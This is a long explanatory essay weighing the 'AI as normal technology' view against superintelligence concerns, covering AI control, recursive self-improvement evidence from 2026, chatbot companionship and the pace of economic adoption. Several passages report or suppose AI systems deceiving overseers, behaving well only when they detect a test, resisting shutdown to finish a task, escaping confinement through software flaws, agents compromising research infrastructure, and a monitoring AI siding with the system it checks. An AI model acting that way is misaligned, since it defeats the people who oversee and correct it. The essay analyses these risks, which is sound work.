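Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They doubt that people will lose control as a result, and they think the word "intelligence" has confused the issue. Nobody has a good way to place mice, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that what matters is power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

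Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can guarantee that AI systems will have good aims, so they would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence concentrate on giving systems good aims because they expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does.

The AI Futures Project mocks the complaint about definitions by applying it to size. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible standard. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't address the claim about power, because a system's intelligence does not determine who controls it.

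Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. Chess is an exception, because it rewards fast calculation and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predict that few real-world tasks will be like chess, and that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that elections involve so much chance that good forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

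The AI Futures Project asks why the limit on forecasting accuracy should be where the best humans happen to be. An observer in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", amateurs with unusually good records, and later found that teams and better software could improve on those. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a fixed limit. Better polls and training will improve forecasts, and people can use them as well as machines can. Their prediction remains testable because they specify forecasters with fairly simple tools. The broader claim is harder to test because, if the human team may always use the best AI available, AI can hardly beat it, even when the humans contribute nothing.

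The persuasion forecast matters because the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome slow institutions partly by influencing the officials who run them. If AI cannot persuade people much better than humans can, much of the bureaucratic delay will remain.

Intelligence and power are different things, and a brilliant prisoner may have very little power. It is much less clear that people can stop intelligence from turning into power. AI systems get most of their power from people who find it convenient to hand it over, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the pressure to do so. They write that if a person has to approve every action, either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect businesses to resist this pressure because poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense.

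Fear of errors becomes a weaker safeguard as AI gets better. A company whose AI agent makes one serious mistake a week will keep the people who supervise it, but a company that has not seen a mistake in ten years will be tempted to let them go. Fear of errors therefore gives people little protection from a competent system whose aims differ slightly from its owner's, though it protects them well from an incompetent one. A capable system might also take power that nobody gave it, for example by finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Separating intelligence from power therefore helps people decide where to put controls, but whether those controls work still depends partly on how intelligent the system is.

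### Work as supervision

If people keep the power, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to spend more of their work using it. They compare this with industrialization. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is surprisingly difficult, as people who have commissioned software know.

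People can supervise an AI system without approving every decision it makes. The essay lists many ways to do this, many of them borrowed from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can watch it for unusual behaviour. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets access only to what it needs for the task. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle loans could let it approve small ones but send every refusal to a person, and could stop it automatically if refusals suddenly doubled. The essay also presents these measures as the main defences against accidents. It argues that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should be responsible for using them, with regulation where market incentives fall short.

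Narayanan took the same position in October 2026, after a year of rapid progress. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (Klein, 2026), the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein asked him whether AI was comparable to electricity or more like "an alien mind". According to a ChatGPT summary of the interview posted on the forum Free Republic, Narayanan answered that a capable model does not automatically control anything important, because people decide what it can access. He attributed the harmful behaviour in security incidents involving AI models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, partly to deliberate training choices and badly designed training environments. He also thought developers could train agents to ask a person when they were unsure, and keep the most persistent agents for specialised work such as scientific research.

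According to the same summary, Narayanan argued that alignment alone would never work perfectly, so developers should also limit what a model can do. He wanted them to confine agents in secure test environments, and to check those environments against agents that can discover new vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that existing security methods would have to evolve. He was asking for more than the word "normal" suggests, and he assumed that an agent good enough at hacking could gain access that nobody had granted.

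The AI Futures Project also supports such controls, but only for systems near human level. It thinks they would be about as useful against anything much more capable as a good password is against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies know that locks are not enough, so they also work hard to make sure their own agents are not working for the enemy. The group wants AI developers to take similar care to build systems that do not want to attack anyone.

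Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making chatbots less harmful, so the two sides disagree mainly about what happens when it fails. They argue that defenders will have capable AI too, and can look inside a suspect system for signs of deception. That works if the defenders' own AI is trustworthy. If developers have made the same mistake in every system, as the AI Futures Project fears, the defenders' AI may side with the system it is supposed to check.

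### Misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are wrong to rely on the model itself to prevent deliberate misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing. Refusing all such requests would make the model less useful to honest customers, but accepting them would also help criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, they would similarly restrict dangerous materials and equipment rather than information that is already widely available.

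Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger. The classic example is an AI system that has the goal of making paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In reply, they describe a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

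Companies do not always test so carefully. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company noticed the fault and took the chatbot down within hours. The AI Futures Project blames Grok's overly literal interpretation of an instruction to avoid political correctness, and notes that millions of people kept consulting the chatbot once it was back online. The episode counts against the claim that over-literal systems fail before they reach the public, but the company's quick response supports part of the normal view.

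A deceptive system is a harder case, because it might behave well on every small errand and badly once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem" that developers can address with tests and continued monitoring. They may be right that it is solvable, but their argument about the robot treats good behaviour in small tasks as evidence of good behaviour in large ones, and deception would make that evidence misleading.

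Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when it might really be zero and research could show this. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations settled whether it would. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation would not settle much. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense.

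The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war and an unknown fact could settle that question too. The group worries mainly that people will mistake uncertainty for safety, as some did in early March 2020. They dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as unlikely because predicting one required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. The group also points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust, a harm Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously.

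The warning is sound, but the essay only partly takes the position it warns against. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on the risk, require companies to report incidents, and build up society's ability to absorb shocks. They oppose using guessed probabilities to justify severe restrictions. The coronavirus example supports both their preference for early information and their critics' preference for early action.

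### The downsides they do expect

The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important were already familiar in the nineteenth century. They include inequality, worse working conditions, heavy job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power, along with newer versions of old political problems, such as mass surveillance and a declining free press. These harms come from people and companies pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying weaknesses that a society already has. One of Narayanan's slides reads, "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

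This forecast is compatible with large and surprising changes. The guide complains that readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and says that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. It also denies that its authors are sceptics at the opposite end of a spectrum from *AI 2027*. Their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept slow diffusion and still doubt that controlling AI will be easy.

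"AI as Normal Technology" limits how far ahead it looks. It describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's and does not claim to know what comes after that. It argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but not for electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project guesses that this view puts the next stage 50 to 100 years away, and replies that even such a distant danger would deserve some preparation now. It mentions climate change and antibiotic resistance, which would be easier problems today if people had acted decades ago. But scientists understood the mechanisms of both early enough to know what to do. Whether AI is similar depends on whether researchers can already identify how control would fail, and the AI Futures Project believes they can.

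The complaint that "normal" is the wrong word is strongest for cognitive work. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that AI will mediate most knowledge work, and he sums up the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." His precedent is the internet, which also came to mediate most knowledge work without making most workers unnecessary. But websites do not draft contracts or choose strategies. If AI did both, human supervisors might understand less and less of the work they supervised.

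In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can do everything a person can do, but better. If it can, he thinks that almost by definition no jobs will be left. This conclusion is too quick, because voters might still insist on human judges, and patients on human nurses. It also leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is that testing, reorganisation and law put years between AI being able to do a job and being allowed to do it. But they too accept that capabilities will keep growing, so the protection they describe depends on people continuing to refuse to hand over authority, even when AI would do the work better.

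## Which features are said to set AI apart from earlier technologies?

Malo Bourgon conceded to a Canadian parliamentary committee that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but he argued that AI is different. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that earlier machines took over one physical or mental task, while a general AI system would do something close to the thinking people do when they work out how to automate a task. He said it could therefore "automate the process of automation", and he called this "different in kind". He added that Alan Turing and I. J. Good were already thinking about how to control such a system when the field was new.

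Bourgon distinguishes AI from earlier technologies by its breadth combined with the possibility that it will improve itself. Other proponents of the AI-specific framing also mention how developers make AI, its pursuit of goals and its humanlike conversation. All five features have precedents, some much closer than others.

### Trained, not designed

Training sets the billions of numbers inside an AI model without anyone choosing them, and reading them tells the model's developers little about what it will do in a new situation. By contrast, an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, because the engineer chose every beam.

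Doctors have also long used treatments that they did not fully understand. People took aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they are safe and effective, and do not require a full explanation of how they work.

Animal breeding is closer to training, because a breeder also selects for results without seeing what changes inside. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the tamest in each generation. Some of their descendants also had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, although later researchers found that some of these traits predated the experiment. AI training can have side effects too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws.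 On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The comparison with drugs fails when a model can recognise a test. A pill has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a trial. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave leading models a mixture of tests and real conversations. The models told them apart much better than chance, though not quite as well as people did. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only when it detects one.

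AI is not the first technology to behave differently when it is being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers installed that software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. Training could produce the same behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find it by inspecting the model.

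### Systems that pursue goals

Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which also teaches them to get past obstacles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so preventing that helps it complete the task, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, information and access to other computers are also useful for almost any goal.

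Corporations also pursue goals that few of the people inside them may share. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's idea of a superintelligence that destroys everything in pursuit of one aim described its own companies. Governments have had centuries to learn to restrain such organisations, and they use audits, liability, competition law and limits on what a company may own. Bureaucracies have a similar problem when officials meet a target and forget what it was for.

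A corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. In 1996, Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, accused it on American television of manipulating nicotine. To do something monstrous, a company would need many employees to go along with it. AI agents could do the same work without any employees, and if every agent was a copy of one model, an order that one accepted would probably be acceptable to the rest. Fines deter companies by reducing their profits, but they can influence an AI agent only through its owner.

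For now, corporations are better than AI at pursuing a goal for a long time. A tobacco company can protect its market for a century, while an AI agent usually gets its goal from an instruction and stops when the task is over. The precedent of corporations therefore applies fairly well to agents on short tasks, even though some have already done serious damage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mentions agents that had compromised the company's own research infrastructure. The precedent will apply less well if companies leave agents running for months with little supervision.

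### One technology for most cognitive work

Electricity was general too, but each use of it needed its own invention, such as the lamp, the motor or the telephone switch. The computer is a closer precedent, since the same machine can do accounts or predict the weather, but a programmer had to write instructions for each job. A large language model learns from text about nearly every subject, and people can give it a new task in ordinary English, so a lawyer and a chemist can use the same model for their work.

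Because of this breadth, a single fault can spread widely. In 1970, around 85 percent of American maize shared a genetic trait that made it vulnerable to a fungus, and the country lost about 15 percent of its crop. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The remedy in both cases was variety and better checks before release, which also makes sense for AI.

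Earlier technologies are a weaker guide to where people go when a machine takes over their work. A telephone switch could not type letters, so young women who might have become operators became secretaries instead, whereas one AI model may be able to do both jobs. Because AI can do many kinds of cognitive work, including research and programming, it can also help build its own successors.

### AI that helps to build AI

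Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. The chip industry is the most useful precedent because economists have measured it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers surely helped, but progress stayed roughly steady because companies kept hiring more researchers.

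The comparison between AI and computer chips may fail because an AI system might become an AI researcher, which its owner could then copy, whereas a faster chip could not become a chip engineer. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose many authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

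Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, explained in a July note that people mean different things by recursive self-improvement. Some count any help that AI gives to AI research. Others reserve the term for a loop that makes growth faster than exponential, or one that runs without people. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. The researchers therefore avoided the term in their technical work and asked how strong the feedback is.

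A simple equation shows why strength matters. Let *A* stand for how good AI is, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much useful research effort increases as AI improves, and β (beta) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, but if β is larger, the added difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress slows. Suppose, for example, that whenever AI becomes twice as good, it does twice as much research (λ = 1), and that the first doubling takes a year.

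| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | β | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 0.6 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 1.6 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 48 months. No real machine can become infinitely good in four years, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies one reason, the time needed for each pass through the loop. If designing and training a successor always takes at least a few weeks, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite on a particular date.

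The equation also leaves out the experiments researchers need to test their ideas, and large experiments occupy many chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra thinking can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, it can. In another model, which accounts for how large the leading systems have become, extra thinking doesn't help much without more computing power. Both models are plausible accounts of the same four companies, so the data do not settle the value of λ.

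A million AI researchers would also be likely to waste effort, as large teams do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if the number of AI researchers rose suddenly, people might not be able to divide up the work fast enough. Agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an attempt to solve this problem. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects more repetition and loss as companies add more agents and chips.

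### The evidence of 2026

Until 2026 almost all of this was theory. The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

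The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, unlike much valuable work.

Outsiders can't check the main reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the result for this reason, and notes METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public the same month. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to models. METR's independence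 makes the headline estimate worth taking seriously, but the figure of 80 percent deserves less confidence because it is a guess based on evidence that readers cannot see.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain later. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first, and it could explain why the speedup looks smaller when the data include other companies' models.

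Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a partial reply. He argues that either AI did much more research than expected or the same research produced more progress than expected, and that each would strengthen a different part of the feedback loop. He became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. In his view, the doubling rules out the most severe shortages of computing power that economists had predicted, but not shortages that appear later. His reply is less convincing if reasoning training was a one-time discovery.

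Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double Anthropic's pace, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Capabilities grow through both better software and more computing power. If each contributed half of the old growth and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in software, so labour would have to speed up ninefold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about twelve times.

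Staff estimates are weak evidence. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, looked at output instead. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieved.

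Cotra sees her figure as a warning, because the same loop could soon make researchers even faster. But her arithmetic also supports the best argument against an explosion. If researchers have to work ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, returns to research diminish very steeply. Since the human workforce cannot grow much faster than it already does, AI would have to keep adding larger and larger speedups to maintain the new pace.

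METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows why the size of the speedup matters in practice. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause. The company said it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

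According to OpenAI's September report, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Agents handled more kinds of work than in January, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because attendance had fallen. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

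OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), an 18 November update, shows that AI agents' abilities are uneven. Without help, the agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. According to GovAI, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months.

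This unevenness matters for the feedback loop. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the researcher would be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and it names computing power as another bottleneck. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

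The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argues that agents can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign of acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR published its results from unreleased models. Those results do not undermine his other arguments. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

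In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from spending data. According to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which means that β is large in the equation above. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because a company can make faster progress by spending much more.

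The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks that in AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can check the results and let a model practise thousands of times. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to become better researchers. But checking a proof takes little computation, whereas checking whether a new training method works on a large model may take weeks on expensive chips. Skill at problems with checkable answers might also not carry over to running a company or curing a disease.

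METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speedup, but computing power was still growing during all these measurements, as companies bought more chips. The evidence therefore shows that AI speeds up AI research, but not what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, which is the case the equation describes. In the July note, METR researchers considered many ways an acceleration could fade, found none of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

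Smith is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Even if he is right, the speed of progress affects how long people have to prepare. GovAI warns that an explosion could bring cyberattacks, pandemics and mass job losses faster than societies can adapt, and could turn one company's or country's small lead into a decisive one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems which build their own successors might also increase the risk of people losing control. Earlier general-purpose technologies did not raise the question of whether they could keep developing without their inventors.

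### A machine that people confide in

Chatbots talk like people because they learn from human writing, and developers then train them further on answers that human raters prefer. As a result, they sound attentive, are available at any hour and seldom seem bored.

People have confided in much simpler machines. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl had used the term "parasocial" for the one-sided friendships that audiences form with radio and television presenters.

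A modern chatbot can discuss a user's divorce in detail and return to it a month later, whereas a television presenter cannot answer a viewer's questions and the early chatbot ELIZA did not understand the answers it got. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

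People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they used. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who had open-ended ones.

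The study can't show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Still, this is much better evidence than Mary Preston had in 1941 when she compared young radio listeners to alcoholics, and it suggests that any serious harm is concentrated among a minority of heavy users.

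AI differs more clearly from the precedents in who controls the relationship. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Television viewers have also mourned cancelled programmes, but they had not been confiding in the presenter, and no broadcaster could change a confidant's personality for millions of people in one day.

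## Is AI spreading and displacing work faster than earlier technologies did?

If AI is a normal technology, it should take decades to change the economy, and most people who lose work to it should eventually find other work. Statisticians already collect data on both. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has reached users faster than the personal computer did, but American productivity is growing at an ordinary pace. The clearest sign of harm to workers is among people looking for their first job, and economists don't yet agree that AI is responsible.

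### The pace of earlier technologies

In 1990, when computers seemed to have done very little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had been just as slow to raise it. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Owners saw no point in scrapping steam-powered factories that still worked, so layouts designed for electric motors became common only as the old plants wore out. Manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

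In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies, so AI could spread much faster than electricity and still fit the historical pattern. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries were getting new technologies sooner than they used to, while the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries used them had widened. A technology can therefore reach a country quickly but play only a small part in people's work for a long time.

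These comparisons also depend on the starting date. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a neural network that learned from examples, so counting from its invention, AI took more than 60 years to reach the public. Electricity took about as long, since Michael Faraday built a primitive electric motor in 1821, 61 years before Edison's power station. It is fairer to count from when ordinary customers could first buy each technology, and by that measure AI has clearly spread faster. This is partly because ChatGPT reached people through phones and internet connections they already had, whereas electricity companies had to run a wire to every building.

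### Many users, few hours

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the most widely quoted comparison. They found that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. The personal computer had reached 20 percent after three years.

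Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out two weaknesses in the comparison. Personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone could try a chatbot for free. Most people who used generative AI also did so rarely, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which assumes that people produce 25 percent more per hour when they use AI.

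The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also mentions the suspicion, which the US government denied, that officials used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025, which would have taken only one conversation. The objection is a good one about influence but weaker about productivity, because those few minutes of shopping depend on warehouse staff and drivers who work all day. It will become stronger as people use more AI agents, because someone who spends one minute instructing an agent may get eight hours of work from it, and a survey of human hours would count only the minute.

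The gap between trying AI and relying on it persisted in 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. Liang's *How AI is changing the workplace* (2026) found that 35.9 percent of workers in Canada had used generative AI for their job in the year before March. The share was 65.6 percent in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3 percent in hotels and restaurants.

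Surveys of companies vary even more. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France, found that two-thirds of French firms were using generative AI at the start of the year. France is probably not that far ahead of the United States, because the French survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, while the Census Bureau includes very small businesses, which are by far the most numerous and are less likely to use AI.

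Neither kind of survey shows who decided to use the technology. Some employees use AI because they find it helpful, and others because their managers insist, in which case Vinsel regards the managers as the real adopters. A company can quickly raise its usage figures by requiring everyone to use a chatbot, even if nobody's work improves.

AI can have many users and still add little to growth. In a hypothetical firm of 100 employees that matches Gallup's averages, 53 use AI and 16 of them use it daily. If each daily user spends one hour of an eight-hour day working with AI, and the other 37 use it too rarely to matter, the firm uses AI in 16 of its 800 daily working hours, or 2 percent. If people produce a quarter more in those hours, the firm's output rises by 0.5 percent. Spread over four years, that is little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far too small to detect in national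 statistics.

Measuring AI's spread by spending gives yet another result, because spending is very uneven. OpenAI's November update on its research put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, while many people use chatbots for free. A survey of daily use would count each as one user. Total investment in AI also includes data centres that companies are building for customers they hope to have later, so it partly measures expected use.

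Productivity matters most for living standards, but it is usually the last measure to respond. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, the low end of its range over the past two years. That is close to the average since the Second World War and below the nearly 3 percent rate of the computer boom in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, a share no higher than before. Of the French firms that used generative AI, only 31 percent told Genre and Parpais that they had already seen productivity gains.

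AI could be useful even if productivity figures are weak. When a company redesigns its work around a new technology, it spends time and money on training and reorganisation, which national statistics mostly do not count as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result a "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity first falls below the true figure and later rises above it. The idea fits what David found about factories. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people would expect slow growth now whether or not the technology eventually transforms the economy.

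AI has gained users faster than electricity or the personal computer did. The evidence for faster economic change is much weaker, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying a technology and reorganising work around it. But AI has had only four years to change the economy, and no earlier general-purpose technology had transformed productivity by that point either.

### How new tasks have replaced old ones

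Knowing why earlier machines did not leave most people without work helps in judging whether AI will displace people as those machines did. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give the standard explanation in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which divide production into tasks rather than jobs. People do some tasks and machines do the others, depending on which costs less.

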